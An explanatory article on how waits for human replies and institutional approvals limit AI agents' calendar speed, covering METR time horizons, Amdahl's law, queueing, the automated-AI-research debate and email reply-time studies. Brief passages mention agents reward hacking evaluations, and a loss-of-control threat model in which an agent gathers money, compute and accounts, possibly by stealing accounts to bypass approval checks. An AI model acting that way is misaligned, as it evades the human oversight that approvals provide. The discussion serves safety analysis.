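# How human replies and institutional approvals limit the speed of AI agents

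## What is the difference between an agent's working time and its waiting time?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to pursue a goal over many steps. Agents often work much faster than people, but many tasks include steps that only a person or an institution can take. For example, a manager may need to answer a question, a bank to check a customer's identity, or a colleague to approve a code change. An agent can therefore finish its own part of a task in minutes and still need days to finish the whole task. The length of these waits affects how much people gain from a faster agent. It also affects how quickly an agent acting against its operators' intentions could gather money, computing power and accounts.

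METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI agents, faces such delays in its own work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an evaluation of a new model takes about 1,000 runs. The agent attempts each task in a test set six separate times, working each time until it finishes or reaches a limit on time or text. In theory all of these runs should take about one day, but in practice the whole process takes at least one to two weeks of calendar time.

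Part of the difference is technical. METR's staff first set up access to the model, choose the software that connects it to its tools, and try it on a smaller practice set. They also restart runs when the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. Another part is human review. Programs and people search the finished runs for reward hacking, in which an agent earns a passing score without doing the task as intended. Several reviewers check the suspicious runs and settle the scores before the analysis begins. METR does not say how many days go to repairs and how many to review, so the comparison does not show exactly how long the agents wait for people. But even if restarts doubled the running time, the agents would work for only about two days out of seven to fourteen.

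In a later evaluation that also involved an outside institution, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 model on five tasks before its release. METR had access to the model for ten business days, or two calendar weeks, though the testing itself may have taken less time. METR then drafted a summary, Anthropic had the opportunity to review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

### The parts of a task's time

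Suppose a company's agent has to set up a paid web service that emails invoices to customers. It needs a decision from the employee who asked for the service, an account with the provider, and money from the finance department.

| Step | Agent's working time | Wait that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Compare providers and draft a setup | 6 minutes | none |
| Ask the employee which plan to buy | 1 minute | 3 hours until the employee replies |
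| Apply for a business account | 3 minutes | 24 hours while the provider checks the company |
| Request the purchase | 2 minutes | 20 hours until the finance department approves it |
| Pay, configure the service and test it | 12 minutes | none |
| Total | 24 minutes | 47 hours |

*Working time* is the time the agent spends computing or acting, here 24 minutes. *Waiting time* is the time when the task cannot proceed until a person or institution acts, here 47 hours. *Calendar time* is the sum of the two, here just under two days, though a weekend in the middle would make it four. An agent that worked twice as fast would finish 12 minutes sooner.

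Two more terms describe how long a particular wait lasts. *Response latency* is the time between sending someone a message and getting their reply, such as the employee's three hours. *Processing time* is the time an institution takes to decide on an application, order or request, such as the provider's 24 hours or the finance department's 20.

An *approval step* is a point in a task that the agent can pass only if a person or institution approves. The account application and the purchase request are approval steps, but the question about the plan is not, since any clear answer lets the agent go on. At an approval step, a refusal can delay the task far more than a slow reply. If the provider turns the company down, the agent has to start again with another provider and wait through another check.

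Waiting time is a property of the task, so the agent can work for another department during those 47 hours. It then completes more tasks in a day, but the invoices go out no earlier.

### Time horizon measures difficulty

METR's *time horizon*, the best-known statistic about AI agents, is the length of task that an agent completes with a stated probability, measured by how long a human expert needs. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours has an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert two hours. People often mistake the time horizon for the time an agent can run.

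METR obtains the number in two stages. First, it pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of a few very slow attempts. For some tasks it has no reliable human times, so it uses estimates. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an interview with one of METR's researchers, gives examples ranging from picking out the file that probably holds a password (a few seconds) to writing a short script to process a small data file (a few minutes) to repairing a neural network whose internal representations of words are in scrambled order (about eight hours).

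In the second stage METR runs the agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. If *t* is the time a task takes a human expert and *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, the curve has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *p* is the predicted chance of success and *β* sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half. The agent's own running time appears nowhere in the formula. Within the limits of the test, an agent that solves a four-hour task in five minutes earns the same credit as an agent that takes all afternoon.

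The same curve gives much shorter horizons at higher success rates. In an example from Epoch AI, a research group, a 2025 model with a 50% horizon of about an hour had an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, and extending the curve to 99% gave less than one minute. The 99% figure is unreliable. Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote the original time-horizon study, explained in a January 2026 note for METR that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, far more than the test suite held.

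Kwa's note also explains that a time horizon is the amount of serial human labour, meaning steps that must follow one another, that an AI system can replace half the time. People often misread it as the length of time the system can work alone. Because the measure counts serial labour, METR would treat a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

According to METR, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. They take fewer actions, often writing code in one go where a person would revise it, and they have less to look up. METR doesn't publish exact running times because they vary greatly depending on which company hosts the model and how the agent is set up.

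### How far the newest figures reach

Time horizons have grown so fast that they have become hard to measure with existing tests. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Less than three months later, its successor reached about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for that estimate and does not take the 12 hours literally, because the suite had few very long tasks and the human completion times for many of those were guesses. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its suite at the time.

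METR has since extended its tests, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The additions include tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing coverage in The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In September 2025, Rein had put the doubling time over the preceding five or six years at seven months.

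A "work week" here means around 40 hours of labour, however many calendar days that takes. Kwa likewise counts a one-month task as 167 working hours.

Two outside analyses suggest that the trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual variation between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-examined 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI does not rise evenly with the time a task takes humans. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder. An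 agent's rise from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

### Why the tests leave waiting out

Even with these corrections, a time horizon would not be a forecast of calendar time, because METR built the original suite from tasks that involve no waiting for other people. The tasks are self-contained and well-specified, and a program can check most of the answers. METR had good reasons for this design. A person hired for an afternoon and an AI model both lack the background that an employee picks up over years, so a task that depended on past conversations would be unfair to both. As a result, the human times include only work. If a tester needs four hours for a task, those four hours don't include any time spent waiting for someone's signature.

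Kwa notes that most projects that take people months require collaboration, but METR's suite had no task with repeated exchanges between the agent and a person. If an agent someday reached a three-year horizon, that result wouldn't show whether it could do a three-year project alone or only with the feedback a human employee would get from a manager. The November additions involved people only at the end, as graders. METR's researchers scored evaluations that models had designed and found none of them useful.

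Ordinary work is different because it can depend on information that only a person has, as in Epoch AI's example of email. A model can write a plausible email faster than any person, but a reply about a possible job depends on whether the recipient wants the job and when they are free to talk. The agent could find some of this in a calendar, but if nobody has written down the rest, it must ask and wait for the answer. Better access to records would remove some of these questions, so the number of waits in a task depends partly on what information an organisation gives its agents at the start.

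Figures from real workplaces do not yet fill the gap. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts based on METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google released on their internal work. Extrapolating the METR trend to 1 September 2026 gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. The central estimates for internal work were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, so the forecast was 133 and 177 times higher. Naam attributes the difference to the messiness of real work, and the comparison is a strong reason not to read a test result as a description of a job. However, it measures which tasks the models complete. A low figure could come from missing context, vague goals or plain mistakes, and it does not show how many hours anyone spent waiting for a reply.

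Measuring waiting time requires another kind of record. Kwa says that working out how much an agent speeds up research would require knowing how long a person spends writing instructions, waiting for the agent's output, checking it and doing the remaining work by hand. He says these data would have to come from detailed software logs or screen recordings. A complete log would also have to record the time an agent spends waiting for a person, as in the invoice example.

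These delays matter to safety as well as to productivity. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) lists among the organisation's main subjects the risk of *loss of control*, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. It also describes a search for better predictors of the capabilities that could lead there. An agent trying to keep running beyond its operators' reach would probably need money, computing power and accounts. If it could get those only through identity checks, contracts and purchase approvals that take weeks, people would have that time to notice and refuse, even if the agent could do a week's work in a few hours. Its coding speed would then be a weaker sign of imminent loss of control than it seems. These checks give no protection if the agent can get the resources without them, for example by using an account it already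 has or stealing one.

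## How much does waiting limit a faster agent?

A faster agent shortens the work in a task but not the waits. Suppose a project takes a human expert 40 hours of work and includes three waits: 4 hours for a manager's reply, 24 hours for an account check and 72 hours for a purchase approval. If each request can go out only after the previous answer arrives, and work stops during each wait, the waits add 100 hours. An expert who otherwise worked without a break would finish after 140 hours. An agent ten times as fast would do the work in 4 hours and finish after 104, and no agent could finish in less than 100.

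As a formula,

T = W/s + L

where *T* is calendar time, *W* is the working time at human speed, *s* is how many times faster the agent works, and *L* is the sum of the waits on the *critical path*, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another.

The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the underlying argument in 1967, about computers with several processors. According to what engineers now call Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a process can save no more than the time that part used to take. If the part took a share *p* of the original time and now runs *s* times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

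S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In the example, work makes up 40 of the 140 hours, so *p* is about 0.29. An agent that works ten times as fast as a human finishes the project 1.35 times as fast, and the limit for an infinitely fast agent is 1/(1 − *p*), or 1.4 times. Going from ten times human speed to a hundred times would save less than four hours, while halving the time the purchase approval takes would save 36.

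Companies therefore have a reason to take people out of the process. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that each step a company hands over to AI increases the disadvantage of keeping the remaining steps in human hands. In the example, removing the manager's reply cuts the project from 104 hours to 100, saving 4% of the time. Removing the account check as well cuts it to 76 hours. Removing the purchase approval then makes the project 19 times as fast, because only the 4 hours of work remain.

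Pistillo and colleagues also cite Anthropic's figure that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time idle, waiting for human input. If every session were a single chain of steps, an infinitely fast model would make the sessions only 1.25 times as fast, while instant replies would make them five times as fast. But an idle session does not always delay a project. Someone running five sessions at once can answer only one at a time, and may be content to let the others wait.

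Total waiting time also tends to grow with the length of the project. In *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), Liang models a task as a series of small decisions, a fixed share of which are new to the agent and need a person's judgement. People must also check the output and correct mistakes. Under these assumptions, a task twice as long takes twice as much human effort. In Liang's simulations, a more accurate agent that caught most of its own errors cut human effort per decision from 0.84 units to 0.36, but doubling the task still doubled the total effort. Liang acknowledges that this result follows almost directly from the assumptions, so the simulations illustrate the model and do not test it. If an agent learned from the person's answers during the task, human effort could grow more slowly than the task, because the agent would need to ask less often as it went on.

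An agent's reliability also affects how often it has to wait. If each step succeeds with a probability of 99%, independently of the others, an agent completes 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. Liang calculates that a person would have to check this agent's work every 22 steps to keep the chance of an error-free stretch above 80%. At 99.9% reliability per step, a check every 223 steps would be enough. If the agent waited four hours for each check, a task of 1,000 steps would involve about 180 hours of waiting at 99% reliability and about 16 hours at 99.9%. Making fewer mistakes can therefore save far more calendar time than working faster.

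### Sending requests early

The example assumes that the agent asks for one thing at a time. If it can file all three requests at the start and keep working, the waits overlap. As long as none of the work depends on the answers, the project ends when the slowest answer arrives, after 72 hours.

| Speed of work | One request after another | All requests at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 140 hours | 72 hours |
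| 2 times as fast | 120 hours | 72 hours |
| 10 times as fast | 104 hours | 72 hours |
| 100 times as fast | 100.4 hours | 72 hours |

A person who sends every request on the first morning can therefore finish before an agent that works a hundred times as fast but waits for each reply before sending the next request. Speed makes no difference in the right-hand column, because even a person can finish the 40 hours of work during the longest wait.

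Usually some of the work can't start until an answer arrives. If 10 of the 40 hours can begin only once the purchase has gone through, the project takes 82 hours at human speed and 73 at ten times that speed. In a more complicated project, the critical path is the longest chain of dependent steps, which a planner finds by adding up the times in every chain. Shortening that chain helps only until another becomes the longest. Suppose the finance department cut its approval time from 72 hours to 12, and all requests again went out at the start with none of the work depending on the answers. An agent at ten times human speed would then finish after 24 hours, when the account check came through. A person would need 40 hours, because the work itself would take longer than any of the waits.

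An agent can file a request early only if it knows what it will need. In the invoice example, the agent could not request the purchase until the employee had chosen a plan. It could have asked finance to approve both plans in advance and then dropped one, but finance would have had twice as many requests to read.

### Many tasks and one approver

An agent that is waiting on one project can work on another, so throughput can rise even when no single task gets faster. At ten times human speed, each project in the example needs 4 hours of the agent's time, so one agent could keep about 26 going at once and finish six a day. At a hundred times human speed, it could finish sixty a day, though each would still take more than 100 hours. John Gustafson similarly argued in 1988 that people with more processors tend to take on larger problems. Liang applies this point to agents, which can let people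 handle more routine work in the same time without speeding up the parts that need human judgement.

Adding agents to the same task is less effective, because they help only when the work can be divided. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compares how quickly teams of different sizes finish tasks. Larger teams were almost no faster on tasks whose steps depended heavily on one another. Even on highly parallel tasks, the speedup was well below the limit given by Amdahl's law, which ignores coordination overhead.

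Higher throughput also sends more requests to the people who approve them. Six projects a day produce six purchase requests, and sixty produce sixty. The formula for calendar time treats the 72-hour approval as fixed, which is reasonable only while the finance department has capacity to spare. The simplest formula for a queue is

average time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

with capacity and arrivals both in items per day. The average time runs from an item's arrival to its approval, including the review itself. For a reviewer who can handle 10 items a day, it is:

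- 0.2 days with 5 arrivals a day
- 1 day with 9 arrivals
- 10 days with 9.9 arrivals

In the last case, the reviewer has an average of about 99 items on their desk. With 10 or more arrivals a day, the pile keeps growing.

The time rises so steeply because a reviewer can't use idle hours to review items that haven't arrived yet. If nothing arrives on Monday morning and several items arrive together in the afternoon, a reviewer with little slack needs a long time to catch up.

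The formula assumes that one reviewer takes items in the order they arrive. Items arrive independently, at random moments but at a constant average rate. Review times also vary at random, with many short reviews and a few long ones (an exponential distribution). Nobody withdraws an item, and the result is an average over a long period. Evenly spaced requests with similar review times would wait much less than the formula predicts, while requests from a group of agents that all submitted their work at midnight would wait longer.

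The formula also assumes that the reviewer works at the same pace and with the same care however long the queue gets. But Pistillo and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output pushes reviewers to approve work without really examining it or to pass the review on to other AI agents. Waiting times may then stay short because the checks have become weaker.

When a reviewer is near capacity, faster agents can make every task slower. If the reviewer can handle 10 items a day and agents raise their submissions by 10%, from 9 items a day to 9.9, the average wait for an answer grows tenfold, to 10 days. Raising the reviewer's capacity to 11 items a day would cut that wait to about 0.9 days.

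### The dispute over automating AI research

Whether Amdahl's law sets a meaningful limit matters most for AI research. If AI systems could do all the work of improving AI, progress might accelerate greatly, but any steps that remained at human speed would limit how fast it could go.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes the faster outcome. In a supplement, *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that AI would multiply the pace of software progress by 5 at the "superhuman coder" milestone, 25 at "superhuman AI researcher", 250 at "superintelligent AI researcher" and 2,000 once a system is far better than people at every cognitive task. Their median forecast put about a year between the first milestone and the last. They have since replaced the model, but the argument over bottlenecks concerns the original.

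Steve Newman objected in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, an essay from the same month. Developing an AI model involves many activities, including collecting data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and testing for safety. A speedup of 2,000 times requires nearly all of them to become faster. In the discussion below the essay, Newman gave an example with 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the workload. Any ten of them would take at least 1% of the original time, so if AI barely helped with ten, progress could become at most 100 times as fast.

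The scenario had already addressed this objection with a hypothetical AI system that was very good at choosing experiments but no help in carrying them out. Carrying them out took half of the researchers' time. If the system chose much better experiments, research could still go more than twice as fast, because each experiment would teach the researchers more. This is an exception to the simple form of Amdahl's law, which assumes that the steps stay the same. Newman replied that better choices in one area cannot make up for every slow activity elsewhere, and that AI would probably learn to choose experiments well only after it had learned to run them.

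The forecast also takes some bottlenecks into account. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times as fast but research only about 5 times as fast. Researchers would still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next. Most of the fivefold gain comes from better use of computing power:

- giving the most important team all the chips for a while (1.5 to 3 times)
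- running smaller experiments (1.2 to 2 times)
- wasting less computation (1.2 to 2 times)
- testing more in each experiment (1.1 to 1.5 times)

They subtract a little because copies of one AI system would share blind spots, and they call the final number a guess.

In a second calculation, a company's researchers all become 30 times as fast while its computing power stays the same, so each hour of research has a thirtieth as much computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that such a cut would slow research to 22% of its usual pace, so the company would progress about 7 times as fast (30 × 0.22). There is little evidence for the 22%. In an informal poll, six AI safety researchers gave a median estimate that a tenfold cut in computing power would slow research to 60% of its usual pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, because work at the leading companies uses more computation,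 and extrapolated from that to the thirtyfold cut.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, changed the debate by pointing out that each milestone refers to the AI's weakest relevant skill. A superhuman AI researcher is therefore, by definition, better than people at whatever would otherwise hold research back. Another reply was that if AI systems were only as good as people at Newman's ten stubborn activities but did them 30 times as fast, the maximum speedup would rise from 100 times to 3,000 times. Any remaining limit would have to come from computing power, not human labour.

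Newman accepted that the argument from Amdahl's law had rested mainly on a misreading of the milestones. The disagreement then moved to how long AI systems would take to reach them. Newman still expected AI to be poor at certain activities for some time, such as judging a business strategy, and thought that many fast copies of a poor judge would be of little use.

Greenblatt's reply addresses the objection about AI systems' ability, but not who has the authority to approve their work. An AI system can be better than everyone in the company at planning a training run and still have to wait for the person who is allowed to approve it. Pistillo and colleagues found that people at the leading companies still made the most consequential decisions in late 2026, such as whether to start a costly training run or release a model. Waits for these decisions would remain on the critical path at every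 milestone in the forecast until the companies chose to remove them.

Limited computing power and the need to run some experiments in sequence could slow research even after people had left the process. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes a shortage of computing power as one of the strongest objections to runaway progress through software alone. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains that the strength of this objection depends largely on whether research labour and computing power are complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other.

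*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) adds that researchers cannot always work in parallel. No number of engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find an improvement, install it and test it before starting on the next. A million AI researchers would also need to avoid repeating each other's work. If the tools for dividing up research improve as fast as the number of researchers grows, the usual forecasts of explosive growth still hold. If the tools improve more slowly, that growth takes longer, and if they improve too slowly, it doesn't happen. Trammell says hardly anyone has measured which case applies.

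### Four views from CSET's workshop

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, brought together researchers from AI companies, government, universities and civil society to discuss how far the automation of AI research could go. Newman was one of the organisers. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, describe four accounts of what might happen:

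- **Explosion.** AI takes over a growing share of research. The gain in productivity rises from perhaps 20% to 10, 100 and then 1,000 times, and faster progress soon removes each bottleneck.
- **Fizzle.** AI takes over a growing share of research here too, but each round of work yields too little to sustain the acceleration, and capabilities level off fairly early.
- **Amdahl's law.** AI automates certain activities, such as writing code and running experiments, but not others, such as inventing new research programmes or operating data centres. The remaining human work keeps progress at a manageable pace.
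- **Expanding pie.** Each time AI takes over one kind of work, researchers find that further progress needs another kind that it can't yet do. Progress may be very fast, but people remain central to it.

Participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress towards very advanced systems or slower progress that would level off much earlier. According to Toner and colleagues, new evidence may not settle the disagreement, because both sides can explain away results that don't fit. At the time, AI models had trouble using a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame the software connecting the model to the computer. When AI automates more tasks, those who expect fast progress see the start of an acceleration, while those who expect slow progress see the easy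 tasks running out.

Figures from 2026 are ambiguous in the same way. Pistillo and colleagues report Anthropic's estimate that its models led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. That rise is hard to reconcile with a version of the Amdahl account in which AI only writes code and runs experiments, but it is still compatible with one in which people keep the final decisions, since leading a piece of work is different from having the authority to approve a training run.

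### What eightfold code output implies

In July 2026, Kwa tried to estimate how much AI had increased researchers' output, given only that contributors at Anthropic were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Code is only part of research, so the answer depends on how much the other parts limit overall output.

Kwa starts with a standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

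Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

Here *Y* is research output, *C* is the amount of code, *N* is the amount of everything else a researcher produces, and *β* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets *β* at one half, roughly the median of what people told him was reasonable. He then assumes that AI gives no help with the other half of the job, so *N* stays the same. If code output grows by a factor *M*, research output grows by

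U = M^β

With *M* = 8 and *β* = 0.5, *U* is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

This formula assumes a particular relationship between code and other work, so Kwa also tries a more general formula. It adds a parameter, the elasticity of substitution (*σ*), which describes how easily one kind of work can replace the other. When *σ* is low, more code is of little use without more of the other work, but when it is high, extra code can largely make up for a shortage of other work. Researchers in the model divide their hours to produce as much research as possible.

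| Elasticity of substitution | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 times |
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

The answer hardly changes because two effects offset each other. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time coding, so it takes a very large speedup per hour to produce eight times as much code, and that speedup frees many hours for other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend more time coding, so a much smaller speedup produces the same output. The two effects almost cancel when *M* is close to *e*² (about 7.4), and the observed value of 8 happens to be near that.

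At an elasticity of zero, other work is a strict bottleneck and the model reproduces Amdahl's law. Even if coding took no time, researchers could at most double their other work by giving it the hours they used to spend on code. Each unit of other work needs a fixed amount of code, so they could use only twice as much code as before. An eightfold increase in code therefore rules out a strict bottleneck within the model. A reader of Kwa's note pointed out that this conclusion assumes researchers divide their time well and waste no code. If code takes almost no time to write, people may write a lot of code they don't need.

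Kwa's caveats mostly concern the quality of the code. He thinks AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, and adjusting the model for this gives a research gain of 2.3 to 2.7 times. AI may also use more lines for the same function. A rough correction based on an earlier METR experiment reduces the eightfold increase in code to 4.4 times and the research gain to between 1.8 and 2.1 times. Researchers may also be producing code of little value, such as a diagram of every dependency in a project, or coding more because they enjoy it. But if AI also made the rest of the work 1.3 times as productive, the basic estimate would rise to 3.2 times. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5 times.

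Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree. Nate Rush found a doubling for an individual researcher plausible but thought Kwa was inferring too much from one number. If AI code were 1.5 times as long as necessary and about half of it had very little value, the true increase in code would be closer to 2.5 times, and the argument would fail. With *β* at one half, a 2.5-fold increase would mean about 1.6 times the research output. Claude has lightly checked the mathematics, but no second person has.

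The overall pace of AI progress also depends on computing power, so it rises less than research output per person. Using a formula from Greenblatt, Kwa converts the 2.8-fold gain in output per person into an overall speedup of about 1.8 times. Doubling the overall pace would require researchers to become about 3.5 times as productive.

The model leaves out waiting time. It divides a researcher's working hours between coding and other activities, and the time a project waits for approval isn't part of either, since the researcher can work on something else meanwhile. Researchers with 2.8 times the output might finish nearly three projects in the time they once needed for one, even if each project still spent 100 hours waiting for replies and approvals. Eightfold code output is therefore evidence against a strict bottleneck in researchers' hours, but it doesn't rule out a bottleneck in approvals.

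The pace at which AI models improve comes closer to measuring calendar time, because it includes any waits. Pistillo and colleagues cite METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, which found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with help from its internal AI systems. Neither this figure nor Kwa's estimate measures how much faster the company would have moved if nobody had needed to wait for an answer.

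## How long do people take to reply, and how often must agents ask them?

A four-hour wait for a manager's answer is plausible, but people's reply times range from a minute or two to several weeks. Most of the evidence comes from email, because mail systems record when each message was sent and when it was answered.

Kooti, Aiello and colleagues (2015), in *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload*, studied 2 million Yahoo Mail users over several months. They looked at 1.3 million pairs of people who had each sent the other at least five replies, to exclude spam and automatic messages. Half of the replies arrived within 47 minutes and more than 90% within a day. The most common reply time was two minutes. The mean was 1,157 minutes, or about 19 hours, because a small number of replies took weeks.

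Messages that arrived at night or at the weekend waited much longer for an answer, so an agent that finishes its part of a task at 2 a.m. on a Saturday gains little from having worked fast. The median reply took 28 minutes from a phone and 62 minutes from a desktop computer. Messages with attachments took 56 minutes, compared with 32 for those without. The best predictor of reply time was how quickly the same person had replied to the same correspondent before, and an agent writing to someone for the first time has no such history.

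On days when people received more email, they replied faster but to a smaller share of it. The share fell from about 25% on quiet days to less than 5% at around 100 emails a day. Those percentages include advertisements and other mail that needs no reply, but the share also fell when Kooti and colleagues counted only messages from people the user had written to. They suggest that busy people check their inboxes often and answer the newest messages, so they no longer see the older ones.

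Median and mean reply times leave out messages that nobody answers, and the Yahoo sample contained only pairs of people who regularly answered each other. Suppose people answered 60% of an agent's requests, as quickly as the Yahoo users did. Half of all the requests would be answered only after 83% of the eventual replies had arrived, which took somewhere between three hours and a day in the Yahoo data. For the 40% of requests that got no reply, the agent would have to decide when to send a reminder, ask someone else or give up.

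### Why a few replies take so long

In 2005 the physicist Albert-László Barabási proposed an explanation for this pattern of many quick replies and a few very slow ones. In the model that Barabási, in *The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics*, describes, a person works through a to-do list of fixed length:

1. Each task on the list has a priority, a random number between 0 and 1.
2. The person does the task with the highest priority.
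3. A new task, with its own random priority, takes the empty place.
4. The person returns to step 2. Occasionally they pick a task at random instead, as someone might because of a deadline.

Even a list of two tasks can produce very long waits. Suppose a manager's list contains an agent's request with a priority of 0.3. Any new task with a higher priority goes first, and each new task has a 30% chance of ranking lower. The request waits for an average of 3.3 new tasks (1 divided by 0.3). A request with a priority of 0.01 waits for an average of 100 new tasks, even if answering it would take ten seconds.

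When Barabási simulated the model, the probability of a wait of length *τ* was roughly proportional to 1/*τ*, a pattern known as a power law. Under this rule, a reply is as likely to take between 100 and 1,000 minutes as between 10 and 100. If people instead did tasks in the order they arrived, or picked them at random, very long waits would be rare. The list in the model never grows and every task takes equally long, so the long waits come from the ranking of tasks rather than a shortage of time.

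Barabási tested the idea on a university's email records and found a similar pattern in one user's replies. The size of a message did not predict how long that user took to answer it, which suggests that priority mattered more than effort. Kooti and colleagues, with far more data, found that longer messages got slower replies, at least up to about 200 words. An agent can probably shorten its waits somewhat by asking short questions, but a short question can still wait a long time if the recipient gives it low priority.

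Slow replies matter more when a task needs several replies. Suppose nine out of ten replies take 1 hour and the tenth takes 72 hours.

| Replies needed | Chance of at least one slow reply | Average wait if the agent asks everyone at once | Average wait if it asks one person after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 3 | 27% | 20 hours | 24 hours |
| 7 | 52% | 38 hours | 57 hours |
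| 10 | 65% | 47 hours | 81 hours |

A task that needs seven replies will more likely than not be held up for three days, even though each person will probably answer within an hour. The slow replies account for almost 90% of the average wait. Cutting them to one day would save almost five hours per reply on average, compared with less than an hour from making all the quick replies instant.

The Yahoo figures give a similar result. Ten replies in a row would take just under eight hours at the median of 47 minutes each, but eight days at the mean of 1,157 minutes. Someone who plans a project around the median reply time will therefore often greatly underestimate how long it will take.

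Stouffer, Malmgren and Amaral soon criticized Barabási's model. In *Comment on The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics*, they pointed out that in the version Barabási considered most realistic, the person does 99.9% of tasks as soon as they arrive. Few people's inboxes work this way. The example with two tasks shows why this happens in the model. The manager gets to the old request only when something even less important arrives, and the new task then stays on the list instead. Over time the leftover task becomes so unimportant that almost everything new goes ahead of it.

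The critics also re-examined the email data, which covered 3,188 accounts over 83 days. The records did not show which messages were replies, so Barabási had counted any later message to the same person as one. Some of these "replies" came within six seconds, faster than the critics could reply with just "yes" without reading the message. In *Log-normal statistics in e-mail communication patterns*, Stouffer, Malmgren and Amaral found that a combination of two log-normal distributions fitted the data much better than a power law. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. The larger group of replies typically took about an hour, and the smaller group about two days.

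This result describes the waits but doesn't explain them, and Stouffer and colleagues considered the explanation an open problem. Johansen objected in *Comment on A.-L. Barabasi, Nature 435 207-211 (2005)* that it was unclear what the log-normal curves would mean, and suggested that part of the delay arises because most people don't read new email as soon as it arrives.

For agents, the choice between the two curves matters less than the fact that both produce a minority of replies that take days. The assumption that the list has a fixed length is a more serious problem. In the model, a new task arrives only when the person finishes an old one, but a group of agents can send requests faster than anyone can answer them. The list would then grow, and even fairly important requests would have to wait.

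### How often agents stop for people

These delays matter more when agents need answers often. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which studies how people use the company's models as agents. Part of it covers Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose sessions the company can follow from start to finish. Anthropic timed each turn from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user.

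The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and had stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months, but the longest turns had quickly grown longer. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in early October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell slightly. Anthropic suggests that it fell because the number of users doubled and people returned to more narrowly defined work after the holidays.

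By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch on full auto-approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong. Auto-approval leaves the agent with fewer approvals to wait for, so the same agent can spend much longer waiting for some users than for others.

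Anthropic also used Claude to classify why the agent had stopped of its own accord, in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. The most common reasons were:

- to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%)
- to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%)
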